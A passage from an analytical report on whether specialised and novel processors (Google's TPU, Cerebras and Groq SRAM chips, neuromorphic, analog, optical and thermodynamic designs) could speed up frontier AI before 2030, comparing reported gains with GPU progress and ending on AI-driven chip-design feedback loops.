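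Several groups built parallel computers in the 1980s and 1990s, but most were better suited to logic programming. The few chips designed for neural networks didn't last because they had no consumer market to pay for improved versions. GPUs had such a market in video games. Hooker illustrates their effect by comparing two projects on the same image-recognition task. Google used 16,000 conventional processor cores in 2012, and a year later another team used two cores and four GPUs.

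The hardware lottery is a reason to expect both surprises and failure from novel hardware. If today's chips are holding back good ideas, a different chip could suddenly make one of them practical, as GPUs did. Nobody would see this in the trends beforehand, because an idea that runs badly on existing machines produces poor results.

But the hardware lottery also makes it hard for new chips to displace GPUs. Developers chose today's AI models partly because they run well on GPUs, so a new chip has to compete at what GPUs do best. A chip designed for something else has few good models to run. Hooker's example is capsule networks, an image-recognition method meant to cope better with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on chips optimised for multiplying tables of numbers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips tuned for the transformer, the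 design behind most current language models, could similarly hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage instead of writing it token by token.

Hooker estimates that a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and that this pays off only if people use the chip for more than three years. A chip begun today would therefore arrive between late 2028 and late 2029, leaving almost no time before the end of 2029 to develop new kinds of model for it. A surprise of this type by then would most likely involve a chip that already exists or is well into development.

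Hooker acknowledges a weakness in the argument. It's hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware, so the theory can explain almost any failure after the event. Neural networks are a convincing case because they eventually succeeded on GPUs, but capsule networks haven't yet had a comparable test.

### Google's first Tensor Processing Unit

Google built its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) to run neural networks. According to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), the company became alarmed in 2013 after calculating that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, speech recognition would require it to double its data centres. Google designed, built and deployed the TPU in 15 months, about half the time Hooker considers typical, and it went into service in 2015.

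The TPU has at its centre a grid of 65,536 small units, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The weights stay in the grid while the data flow from one unit to the next, so the chip doesn't have to return to memory after every step. The engineers left out most of the circuitry that lets a general-purpose processor handle varied work.

Jouppi and colleagues tested the TPU on six programs that represented 95 percent of Google's neural-network inference. On average, weighted by how much Google used each program, the TPU was 15 times as fast as Nvidia's K80 GPU and 29 times as fast as a contemporary Intel processor. A TPU server also did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as a GPU server. If chips double in performance every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law, a 15-fold gain would take nearly eight years.

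That overstates the jump somewhat. Jouppi and colleagues excluded a newer Nvidia design because it lacked protection against memory errors, which Google required. The speedup also varied widely between programs. The TPU was 60 times as fast as the K80 on one program and no faster on another. Four of the six programs spent much of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. According to the engineers' model of the chip, quadrupling the memory speed would have made the average program three times as fast, while quadrupling the clock rate would have barely sped up those four programs, consistent with Amdahl's law.

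Even a true eight-year jump in the chip didn't cause a jump in AI. Google still bought GPUs to train its models and used the TPU to run them. One of the six programs came from AlphaGo, which beat a human champion at the board game Go, so the chip contributed to a famous result. But it mainly let Google offer existing kinds of model to more people at lower cost.

### Keeping the model on the chip

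Memory bandwidth is often an even tighter limit for large language models. A GPU that reads its memory at 8 terabytes a second needs at least 12.5 milliseconds to fetch 100 gigabytes of weights, so a single user gets at most 80 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic is. Operators can spread the model over several GPUs, but the GPUs must then keep exchanging results.

GPUs store the weights in separate memory chips beside the processor. The alternative is static memory (SRAM), which sits on the processor itself. SRAM is much faster, but it takes up a lot of space and costs far more per bit.

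The US company Cerebras makes room for SRAM by building enormous chips. Manufacturers normally print many chips on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cut them apart. Cerebras leaves the wafer whole, with 900,000 small processing cores and 44 gigabytes of SRAM spread among them. Every wafer contains defects, so Cerebras makes 970,000 cores and wires each batch differently to avoid the faulty ones, according to *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

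A Cerebras wafer has 44 gigabytes of SRAM. That is a lot for SRAM, but a current GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory beside it. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights would fill at least 23 wafers. Cerebras therefore splits large models by layer, so that each wafer holds a few layers and passes only its intermediate results to the next.

The fastest results come from several announcements. Cerebras published a comparison with Nvidia in May 2025, and insideHPC's *Cerebras Reports 3,000 Tokens Per Second Inference on OpenAI gpt-oss-120b Model* (2025) repeats a claim the company made that August. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports a test of the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, and Cerebras (2026) describes a faster version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured two of these four speeds.

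| Model | Weights | Tokens per second on Cerebras | Fastest GPU result in the comparison | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 2,522 | 1,038 | Artificial Analysis |
| gpt-oss-120B | 120 billion | 3,000 | none given | Cerebras |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 981 | about 146 | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | undisclosed | up to 750 | none given | Cerebras |

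Where a comparison exists, the advantage is large, at 2.4-fold to 6.7-fold, but far smaller than the difference in memory speed. One wafer can read its memory at 21 petabytes a second, over 2,000 times as fast as the GPU in the example above and hundreds of times as fast as eight such GPUs together. Once the weights arrive almost instantly, other steps limit the speed, including the arithmetic and the transfer of results between wafers.

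Cerebras's cloud revenue doubled to $152 million in 2025, according to Sacra's *OpenAI's side chip* (2026), and Xie and colleagues report that OpenAI has agreed to take 750 megawatts of computing capacity by 2028. The company's wafers can therefore serve large commercial models, but they are expensive. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for one system cost about $450,000, and they judge that chips of this type generally produce fewer total tokens per watt and per dollar than GPUs because they have less memory for serving many users at once.

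Groq, another US company, uses the same principle on a smaller scale. Its latest chip has only 500 megabytes of SRAM, so a model with 100 gigabytes of weights needs at least 200 of them. In December 2025 Nvidia, the dominant GPU maker, licensed Groq's technology and hired some of its staff. Xie and colleagues think the deal was worth at least $20 billion to Nvidia. Nvidia evidently takes fast inference seriously, and it can now use Groq's design in its own products.

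The start-up Taalas goes further and builds the weights of one model into the circuits. A chip like this doesn't need to fetch the weights at all, but it can't run a different model, which is a serious drawback while new models overtake old ones so quickly. Hard-wired chips make most sense for a stable task that an older or smaller model already does well enough, so they are unlikely to produce new capabilities at the frontier.

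### Does speed become capability?

A faster chip doesn't change a model's answers. Cerebras says its version of GPT-5.6 Sol has the same weights, numerical precision and reasoning settings as the standard one. In the company's own tests, the Cerebras version finished a sample of legal, financial, engineering and other professional tasks 5.6 times as fast as the standard service. It was 6.9 times as fast on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems.

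The gap between those two numbers suggests that other delays soon limit the gain from a faster chip. Steps that didn't speed up, such as running a program or opening a file, could explain the lower figure for the professional tasks. If the model itself ran 6.9 times as fast in both tests, those steps would need to take only about 4 percent of the original time. They would also cap the total speed-up at about 25-fold, even with an infinitely fast chip.

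A model can use the extra speed to make more attempts at a problem. If it has a 20 percent chance of solving the problem, five independent attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 67 percent. Ten attempts raise it to 89 percent and fifteen to 96 percent, so the third batch of five adds only 7 percentage points. This assumes that something can recognise the right answer and that the attempts don't all fail for the same reason. Fast chips add little here, because an operator can run fifteen attempts side by side on ordinary GPUs.

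Speed matters more for a long chain of reasoning, where each step depends on the one before. A chip that is 6.9 times as fast lets a model do in one hour the reasoning that would take nearly seven hours on the slower chip. If a model's score rises by the same amount each time its reasoning doubles, the faster chip raises the score by 2.8 times that amount. Raising it by as much again would take about 48 times the original reasoning. A user could also get the first gain on the slower chip by waiting nearly seven hours.

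The gain in capability is therefore greatest when there is a deadline, or when a person must respond at every stage. Many customers value this speed. Xie and colleagues describe a fast mode for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that cost six times the normal price for a promised 2.5 times the speed. It accounted for 80 percent of SemiAnalysis's spending on AI in April 2026, and many of the firm's engineers refused to switch to the newer Opus 4.7 because it had no fast mode. One firm's habits are limited evidence, but these engineers gave up some capability to get speed, which suggests that buyers value speed separately from capability.

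Fast inference could also speed up the training of better models. In reinforcement learning, a model has to finish its attempts at a task before it can be trained on them, and an attempt at a long task may take hours. Faster chips would shorten that wait. But training also requires a huge number of attempts, and generating that many depends more on total output per dollar, where GPUs have the advantage, than on the speed of each attempt.

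### Compared with ordinary GPU progress

GPUs have improved rapidly in recent years. Xie and colleagues compare Nvidia's H100, from 2022, with a system of 72 linked GB300 chips from 2025. When each user gets 40 tokens a second, each GPU in the newer system produces 20 times as many tokens per second for all users together. At 120 tokens a second per user, it produces 100 times as many. Over three years, these gains amount to factors of 2.7 and 4.6 a year. They are well above the pace of Moore's law because they include better software and better connections between chips.

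At those rates, the 6.7-fold lead that Cerebras had with Kimi K2.6 equals 1.2 to 1.9 years of GPU progress, and its 2.4-fold lead with Llama 4 Maverick equals less than one year. The comparison is rough because it compares speed for one user with throughput for many. The company's lead was probably larger when it launched its inference service in 2024. *Blackwell vs Cerebras* (Wang, 2025), a company article, gives 1,000 to 3,000 tokens a second for Cerebras at the time and 50 to 100 for GPU services. Even a tenfold lead would equal only 1.5 to 2.3 years of GPU progress, which is close to the threshold for a jump, and the jump would be in how quickly existing models respond.

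AI's past rate of progress already includes the gains from better GPUs. To raise that rate, a new processor would have to improve the whole process of training and running models by more than the next generation of GPUs would, and maintain that advantage over later generations.

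## How close are brain-inspired, optical and analog processors to running leading AI models?

Google's first TPU and the Cerebras wafer rearrange ordinary digital arithmetic so that data travel less. Neuromorphic, analog, optical and thermodynamic processors change how a machine represents or combines numbers. Their developers often report savings of a hundredfold or more. But most published experiments on these processors use models with a few million to a few hundred million weights, while a large current model such as Kimi K2.6 has a trillion.

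Each design makes one operation far more efficient and leaves others mostly unchanged. Its value for AI therefore depends on how much of a model's total time and energy goes to that operation, and on whether the model fits on the chip.

### Neuromorphic chips

A neuromorphic chip avoids repeatedly fetching the same weights by dividing its memory among many small cores, each of which permanently holds the weights for its own group of artificial neurons. Each neuron has a state, a number that the core updates as messages arrive. When a neuron's output isn't zero, its core sends a message to the cores that hold the connected neurons. A receiving core multiplies the message by the weight of the connection and adds the result to the receiving neuron's state. An output of zero triggers no message, so it uses almost no energy.

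Neuromorphic chips reduce the work of fetching weights and multiplying by zero, but sending messages between cores still takes time. Intel's research chip Loihi 2 has 120 cores joined by a grid of links. *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2* (Timcheck, Pierro and Shrestha, 2026) found that the chip's time per step can be predicted from its slowest single activity, which may be arithmetic, reading weights, updating neurons or traffic on the busiest link. When engineers place the cores for a layer in a simple rectangle, congestion makes the running time grow faster than the layer does. Timcheck and colleagues attribute the slow mainstream adoption of neuromorphic chips to the great variety of hardware and software in the field, and to competition from processors with mature software and many developers.

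Transformers are a poor match for this kind of chip because they compare each new token with all the earlier ones, which requires large matrix multiplications and a store of intermediate results that grows with the text. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a different kind of language model, with 370 million weights and no matrix multiplication. Every weight in its main tables is −1, 0 or +1 times a scale shared by the whole table, so the chip can add, subtract or skip instead of multiplying. About 35 percent of these weights are zero.

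The model also replaces the comparison with earlier tokens by a running summary. For each number in the summary, the update is

new state = f × old state + (1 − f) × new input

The model calculates f, which lies between 0 and 1, from the current token. A value near 1 keeps most of the past, and a value near 0 mostly overwrites it. The model still multiplies individual numbers here, but not whole tables. The summary stays the same size however long the text gets.

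Abreu and colleagues put each of the model's 24 sequential blocks on its own Loihi 2 chip. The system generated 41.5 tokens per second and used 0.405 joules per token at every text length from 500 to 16,000 tokens. They also ran two ordinary transformers, with 400 million and 500 million weights, on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU module that draws at most 15 watts. Those models generated 13 to 15 tokens per second and used 0.72 to 1.2 joules per token. Loihi 2 was about three times as fast and used roughly half the energy per token, or about a third for the longest texts.

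In the main text, Abreu and colleagues call the Loihi results estimates from a preliminary implementation, but they explain in the appendix that they got the 41.5 tokens per second and 0.405 joules per token by running all 24 blocks and measuring the power directly. They had first measured one block on one chip and estimated from it that the full model would generate 71.3 tokens per second at 0.059 joules each. The full system therefore used almost seven times as much energy per token as estimated. Both versions leave out the layers that turn tokens into numbers at the start and numbers back into tokens at the end. Adding the final layer would take about seven more chips.

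The models being compared also differ in accuracy. The model without matrix multiplication averaged 39.8 percent on six standard language tests when adapted to Loihi's 8-bit weights and tested on a GPU, while the larger of the two transformers averaged 51.1 percent. Guessing would average about 33 percent, because four of the tests offer four choices per question and two offer two. The transformers also ran with 16-bit numbers, which may have slowed them down.

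Whether Loihi 2 uses less energy than Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, depends on the workload. When the H100 generates text for a single user, most of the chip sits idle, and the same 370-million-weight model uses about 10 joules per token, some 24 times as much as on Loihi 2. When the H100 reads a 16,000-token prompt, it can process many tokens at once. It then uses 0.9 millijoules per token, against 3.7 on Loihi 2, and is nearly 13 times as fast. Loihi 2's advantage is greatest with one user at a time, but companies that run leading models try to keep every GPU busy with many users.

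At 15 million weights per chip, a leading model with a trillion weights would also need about 65,000 chips, while the largest Loihi 2 system has 1,152. A 24-chip system serving a single user also wastes energy, because only one chip works on a token while the other 23 wait and still draw power. If the model had twice as many blocks, twice as many chips would wait for twice as long, so the wasted energy would quadruple. Operators could avoid this by giving the waiting chips other users' tokens, but the chips would then compete with GPUs at serving many users at once, which GPUs do efficiently.

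### Analog in-memory computing

An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, meaning how easily current flows through it. It represents each input as a voltage, or as a pulse whose length varies. *Phase change memory based hardware accelerators for deep neural networks* describes how such a chip uses two laws of physics to multiply and add. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell equals voltage times conductance. By Kirchhoff's current law, currents that flow into the same wire add up. If inputs of 0.2 and 0.4 volts reach cells with conductances of 3 and 2 microsiemens, the wire carries (0.2 × 3) + (0.4 × 2) = 1.4 microamperes. An array with hundreds of rows and columns computes every column's sum at once, without moving the weights.

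The rest of the computer is digital, so the chip has to convert its inputs into voltages or pulses and its output currents back into numbers. An array with n rows and n columns performs n² multiplications with about 2n conversions, or about n/2 multiplications per conversion. That works out to 8 for a 16 × 16 array and 256 for a 512 × 512 array. Big arrays are therefore much more efficient, but their long wires lose voltage and errors from their many cells accumulate.

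Limited capacity has held these chips back for years. Quanta Magazine (2022) explained that AI researchers could easily overlook earlier energy-saving chips because those chips couldn't run a sizable neural network, and presented NeuRRAM, a chip with 3 million memory cells, as the exception. *Analog Foundation Models* (2025) proposes using the many-layered flash memory that manufacturers already make for data storage. If this memory could also do the arithmetic, it might hold models with billions or even trillions of weights.

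IBM and the memory maker Micron have now built a prototype of this kind. Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *3D-NAND-CIM*, describe a logic chip bonded to a stack of flash memory, with room for about 24 million weights. Their chip shows how much work surrounds the cheap multiplication:

- A conductance can't be negative, so each weight takes four cells. Two of them carry its value and the other two stay at the lowest conductance.
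- Each cell can take one of 16 target conductances, which is nominally 4 bits. Because of noise and programming errors, the results are as accurate as a digital chip would achieve with 3 to 4 bits per weight.
- A converter measures each output by counting how often the current fills a tiny capacitor. The chip feeds in an 8-bit input as a series of pulses, and normally any charge left in the capacitor after a pulse is lost. The team added a circuit that keeps this charge, which markedly reduced the error.

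Narayanan and colleagues tested the chip with an 11-million-weight network that sorts small photographs. The chip did the matrix operations and ordinary software did the rest. Accuracy was 95.96 percent with 10 categories, against 96.39 percent for software alone, and 76.57 percent with 100 categories, against 79.8 percent. The loss grew from 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points on the harder task. That is some reason to worry about much deeper models, but two tests are too few to establish a pattern.

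The prototype stores about 5 million weights per square millimetre, 12 times as many as the densest earlier analog chip in the team's comparison and at least 70 times as many as IBM's own earlier chips. At that density, a trillion weights would take up 0.2 square metres, or a little under three standard wafers. Cerebras would need at least 23 wafers at one byte per weight, though it would store the weights more than twice as precisely. The density could rise further, because the flash occupies only about 0.25 of the prototype's 5 square millimetres. Converters and control circuits take up nearly all the rest, and Narayanan and colleagues expect to shrink them by removing features needed only for testing.

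The chip is less energy-efficient than the two earlier IBM chips in the comparison. It performs up to 4.2 trillion operations per second per watt, while they reached about 10 trillion and 20 trillion. All the layers of the stack share one set of converters and have to take turns using it, so adding layers increases capacity but not speed.

Two tasks remain awkward for any such chip. The first is the transformer's comparison with earlier tokens, because the numbers involved change with each token and flash is slow to rewrite. Narayanan and colleagues suggest using analog chips for the fixed weights and conventional memory for these changing numbers. The second is training, which alters every weight many thousands of times. The realistic plan is to train on GPUs and then copy the weights across, but a model trained without analog noise may lose accuracy. Developers usually deal with this by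 retraining the whole model with simulated noise, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) presents a method that avoids retraining the full model.

Some analog chips aim at precise scientific calculation instead. In October 2025, NetEase carried a report that a Peking University team had matched digital precision in separating overlapping radio signals, with 100 to 1,000 times the throughput and energy efficiency of top digital processors. Nanjing University's *NJU team develops record-breaking analog in-memory chip with highest computational precision* announces record accuracy, but lists low accuracy and limited stability as continuing problems for analog computing in general.

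### The Peking University brain-mapping chip

Another Peking University team has come closest to joining AI, novel hardware and neurotechnology. *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (Cai, Tao and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) describes an analog in-memory chip that runs a neural network to map the surface of the brain.

The chip begins with a smooth closed surface and moves its points step by step until they follow the folds of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. A small pre-trained neural network determines the direction and speed of each point. The chip also has to set the length of each step, because long steps cause errors and short steps waste time. Ordinary software takes a step, estimates the error and adjusts the length.

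Cai and colleagues replaced that search with a physical process. The chip's cells contain a material that switches between an ordered and a disordered state when heated. After programming, their conductance slowly drifts. This is normally a defect because it corrupts stored weights. According to TrendForce's *Chinese Researchers Developed the World's First Phase-Change Memristor-Based Neural Dynamical System Chip* (2026), the drift is predictable enough over certain intervals that the team could use it to set the step length. Other cells of the same type hold the network's weights.

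The team made the chip with an old, inexpensive 40-nanometre process, and its computing arrays cover only 0.28 square millimetres. One step of the calculation takes 2.12 milliseconds. Chik (2026) reports in *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* that a whole surface takes less than half a second. The team says this is 50 to 478 times as fast as an Nvidia A100.

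The A100 dates from 2020, so the chip's advantage over a current GPU would be smaller. The A100 is also a general-purpose processor, while the chip does one job. Cai and colleagues report that their chip is 3.8 to 36 times as fast as the best specialised hardware for the same kind of calculation and uses 12 to 25 times less power. That comparison is a better measure of what the new memory cells contribute. The comparison with the A100 also uses "hardware measurements and simulations", so part of the 478-fold figure comes from a model of the system.

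Little of the gain would carry over to other AI models. Zheng and Valov (2026), in *利用物理特性实现存内计算*, a commentary translated from *Science*, estimate that moving weights causes about a quarter of the delay on conventional hardware. Eliminating that quarter would make the calculation only 1.3 times as fast. Most of the speed-up must therefore come from the search for the step length, which a language model doesn't have, and from tailoring the circuits to the task. The network is also tiny, with fewer than 40,000 weights if the arrays are about as dense as those in IBM's chips with the same type of memory.

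Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) has a misleading title. The chip calculates the shape of a brain, and "speed" refers to calculation steps that take milliseconds, as signals between neurons do. The lead author told Chinese media that the chip opens new possibilities for brain-computer interfaces, but a decoder for such an interface needs to interpret rapidly changing electrical activity, while the folds of the cortex that the chip reconstructs don't change from moment to moment. Surgery is a more convincing use, because the brain shifts during an operation and the chip could let a surgeon follow its surface in real time. Faster reconstruction would save less time in diagnosis, because the scan itself takes minutes.

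Zheng and Valov are enthusiastic about using a material's flaws to compute. They also ask whether the cells can store more levels, whether the controlled drift stays stable over a wider temperature range, and how much error builds up during long use.

### Optical processors

Many optical processors multiply by dimming light. *Green Light* (2026) describes a common design based on microscopic rings, each tuned to one colour. One ring sets the brightness of its colour to represent an input, and a second ring lets through a fraction that represents the weight. If the brightness is 0.5 and the fraction is 0.4, the emerging light has a brightness of 0.2. A detector receives all the colours together and produces a current that represents their sum, and a converter turns that current into a digital number.

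The multiplication happens as the light passes and needs almost no extra energy, but the lasers, rings and conversions do use energy, and the weights are still stored in electronic memory. Some light is also lost on the way, and neighbouring colours interfere with one another, which limits how many multiplications one unit can do at once. The rule about array size for analog chips applies here too. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports an analysis in which optics saves energy mainly with large models and large batches of work, because only then does the energy saved on multiplication exceed the fixed energy used for conversion.

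The optical cores in published experiments are still very small. *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) describes one that multiplies 16 × 16 tables of numbers. The researchers used it to run BERT-mini, a small four-layer transformer, which sorted news articles by subject. They cut the model's large tables into 16 × 16 tiles and processed them in sequence. The optical version gave much the same answers as the electronic one, and it also tended to confuse business with science and technology.

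The four layers of the standard BERT-mini contain about 3 million weights, so one pass through them takes about 12,000 tiles. A trillion-weight model would take almost 4 billion. The core can use each tile for many articles before loading the next, so it needs fewer loads per article. That works well for sorting a large batch of articles, but a chatbot that writes one token at a time for one user would have to reload the tiles for every token. The researchers also trained a network through the optical core, but on XOR, a textbook logic problem with only four cases.

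The British company Lumai claims to be much further along. Its *A first for optical compute running billion parameter LLMs in real time* presents a server that runs Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Lumai (2026) puts the energy saving at up to 90 percent against "conventional architectures", and since April it has offered the server to large customers for evaluation. If the claim holds, the larger Llama model is by far the largest run on any processor in this group. But the claim is the company's own, and it names no competitor for the energy comparison. TechIntelPro's *Lumai Launches World's First Optical Computing System for Billion-Parameter LLM Inference* (2026) also describes the processor as a hybrid, so the result's significance for optical computing depends heavily on how much of the work the optical part does. Energy is only part of the cost of running a model,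 so even a confirmed 90 percent saving would reduce the total cost by much less.

Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *New optical chip can help advance generative AI* (2025) introduces LightGen, which its developers call the first all-optical chip to support large-scale models that generate images and other content.

Investors have put a lot of money into optics, but the resulting products mostly carry data between GPUs. Lightmatter, a US company valued at $4.4 billion, is developing an optical AI processor, but *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* notes that its recent products are overwhelmingly connections between chips, including one that carries 114 terabits per second. Optics may well improve leading AI models through such connections before it does any of their arithmetic, but a better link between GPUs is part of the ordinary progress of GPU systems.

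### Thermodynamic processors

Engineers normally work hard to keep random electrical noise out of a chip. A thermodynamic processor uses the noise to draw random samples. Its basic unit is often a probabilistic bit, or p-bit, a circuit that keeps flipping between 0 and 1. Signals from other p-bits make one value more likely. If those signals add up to x, the chance of a 1 is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

At x = 0 the chance is 50 percent, and at x = 2 it is 88 percent. Programmers choose the strength of the connections so that, once the network has settled, some patterns of 0s and 1s appear much more often than others. In an image generator, the common patterns would be those that look like real pictures. Reading the p-bits at any moment then gives a random sample.

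A digital chip would have to calculate each probability and generate a random number to go with it. In the thermodynamic chip, physical processes supply both, but the network takes time to settle. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) derives general limits on how far such a machine can reduce its errors, energy use and running time together.

For each token, a language model does billions of multiplications and additions, then samples once to choose the token. Even if that sampling took no time or energy, the total would barely fall. Thermodynamic chips could matter a great deal only if developers build good models of a different type, with random sampling at every stage.

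The largest energy savings promised in this field come from calculations. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) estimates that, on a simple example, a thermodynamic computer would use less than a ten-millionth of the energy of a digital neural network. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) cites simulations in which image-generating methods need between a ten-thousandth and a millionth of the energy a GPU uses. It also offers a general way to program thermodynamic chips, but all its demonstrations run in software. The models tested are also basic. *The thermodynamic freedom of a thermodynamic computer* (2026) simulates a machine that performs about as well on a standard classification task as a simple multilayer perceptron, one of the oldest kinds of neural network.

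The US start-up Extropic has shipped a few units of a desktop system built around its X0 chip, which it says is too small to be commercially useful (Extropic, 2025). It claims savings of several orders of magnitude over GPUs for "a Z1-like chip", a more advanced design (Extropic, 2026). Normal Computing, another US company, has produced CN101, a chip that solves systems of equations and draws samples. The British research agency ARIA presented it in *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026). The company plans a successor for high-resolution image generation in 2026 and another for video in late 2027 or early 2028.

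The largest machine, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, has a million p-bits spread over several chips. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* reports that the machine can match the quality of a GPU's solutions on several kinds of hard problem. The machine solves these problems by random search, so the result is little evidence of how well it would run a language model.

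*Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026) points out that ordinary digital circuits can imitate noise with random streams of bits, so noise itself isn't essential to the approach. The paper's design for an image generator, which uses superconducting circuits, is 32 to 51 times smaller than a conventional version in the same technology, but takes longer to produce each image.

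### The results side by side

| Design and source | Task | Model size | Baseline | Reported gain | Measured or simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuromorphic, Abreu and colleagues | Generating text | 370 million weights | Jetson Orin Nano running transformers of 400 and 500 million weights | About 3 times as fast, half the energy | Measured on 24 chips, without first and last layers |
| Analog flash, Narayanan and colleagues | Sorting small photographs | 11 million weights | The same network in software | None; 0.4 to 3.2 points less accurate | Matrix operations measured, the rest in software |
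| Analog phase-change memory, Cai and colleagues | Mapping the brain's surface | Probably under 40,000 weights | Nvidia A100 | 50 to 478 times as fast | Both |
| Analog resistive memory, NetEase | Separating radio signals | Not a neural network | "Top digital processors" | 100 to 1,000 times the throughput and efficiency | Press report of the team's claim |
| Optical, *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* | Sorting news articles | BERT-mini, about 3 million weights in its layers | The same model on electronics | Similar answers | Measured, with electronic support |
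| Optical hybrid, Lumai | Generating text | 8 and 70 billion weights | "Conventional architectures" | Up to 90 percent less energy | Company claim |
| Thermodynamic, UC Santa Barbara | Several hard problems | 1 million p-bits | GPU | Equal quality of solutions | Measured |
| Thermodynamic, *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* | Generating data such as images | Simulated p-bit networks | GPU | 10,000 to 1 million times less energy | Simulated |
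| Thermodynamic, *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* | A simple example | Small network | Digital neural network | Over 10 million times less energy | Estimated |

The reported gains tend to be smaller where the evidence is stronger. Gains of ten-thousand-fold or more come from simulations or estimates, and the 478-fold gain is partly simulated and applies to one narrow task. In the experiment closest to everyday use of a language model, the hardware was three times as fast and used half the energy, but with a weaker model.

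The gap in model size is just as large. A trillion-weight model is about 2,700 times the size of the one on Loihi 2 and 90,000 times the size of the one on the IBM and Micron chip. An older analog chip in Narayanan and colleagues' comparison has room for 76 million weights, but a trillion is still about 13,000 times that. The model Lumai claims to run, Llama 70B, is about one-fourteenth the size of a trillion-weight model, but it isn't a leading model.

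### From prototype to production

These prototypes would need more than extra capacity to become products. A chip that now does only the matrix operations would have to run a complete model, together with any digital parts it needs. It would also have to stay accurate for years, at different temperatures, and across millions of cells that inevitably differ slightly. Developers would have to write software that fits new models to the hardware. The whole machine, including memory, conversion and cooling, would have to beat a current GPU at the same accuracy, and a factory would have to produce it in quantity.

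Hooker estimates that each chip takes two to three years, so if a design begun now produced only another prototype, there would be no time for another attempt before the end of 2029. Money can help. In July, Extropic (2026) announced a letter of intent from the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million in research funding, though this is an early step towards production. Lumai has the shortest path, because customers can already test its server.

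Developers have several answers to this scepticism. Extropic's *Thermodynamic computing from zero to one* makes a version of the hardware-lottery argument, that a poor fit with today's models doesn't prove the new chips are inferior. Extropic also argues that demand has shifted towards probabilistic work and that energy has become the main constraint. Energy is scarce, but that also gives GPU makers a strong reason to improve efficiency, and a new type of model would still have to catch up with transformers in quality. Analog developers can answer doubts about capacity better than they could a few years ago, because stacked flash already stores weights very densely. Optical developers can point out that their disadvantage in conversion shrinks as the tables get larger, so small prototypes understate what a large machine could do.

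The most persuasive reply is that many useful tasks don't need a leading model. Abreu and colleagues are interested in voice assistants and chatbots on battery-powered devices, which serve one user at a time and need to respond quickly. With a 500-token prompt, their Loihi system was ready to produce its first token after 99 milliseconds, compared with 659 for one of the transformers on the Jetson. Engineers are also exploring neuromorphic circuits for detecting epileptic seizures and for sorting the signals of individual neurons inside an implant. Models for such work can be tiny, and whether a device is practical may depend on saving a few thousandths of a watt.

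Even there, these processors compete with other digital chips as well as GPUs. Taalas's hard-wired digital chip runs an 8-billion-weight Llama at 17,000 tokens per second, according to *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (Willison, 2026). Phones and other small devices increasingly contain low-power digital processors designed for neural networks, and Abreu and colleagues expect their advantage over some of these to be smaller than over the Jetson.

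## Can AI speed up the development of its own hardware?

New kinds of processor take years to develop, so a hardware surprise before 2030 would be more likely if AI could shorten that time. Better chips might then lead to better AI, which could design still better chips. Whether this cycle speeds up progress rapidly depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next and how long the next takes.

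### Three feedback loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, distinguish three loops:

- Software. AI finds better algorithms and training methods, which produce better AI on the same chips.
- Chip technology. AI helps to design chips that do more work per dollar or per watt.
- Chip production. AI and robots help to build more factories and more chips.

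They call their work a rough research note, but the distinction is useful because the loops run at very different speeds. Developers can start using a better algorithm within weeks, whereas a new chip or factory takes years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines a loop's generation time as the time needed to go around it once, and argues mathematically that growth can't shoot up towards infinity unless the generation time rapidly falls towards zero. Such a fall is very hard to imagine for a loop that includes building a factory.

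A feedback loop sustains itself if each round of improvement causes at least as much improvement in the next. Suppose one round of AI research adds 10 points to some measure of AI's ability, and the better AI then adds 8 points in the next round, 6.4 in the one after, and so on. The gains shrink towards zero, and their total never exceeds 50 points. If every round added 10 points, progress would continue at a steady pace. If the gains grew from 10 to 12 to 14.4, progress would accelerate without outside help.

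The fading loop is still useful because it turns 10 points into 50, but a loop that is already running has to get stronger to cause a step change.

Research also tends to get harder as a field matures. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate. AI has to make up for this growing difficulty before it can speed up progress.

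### Does AI design better chips?

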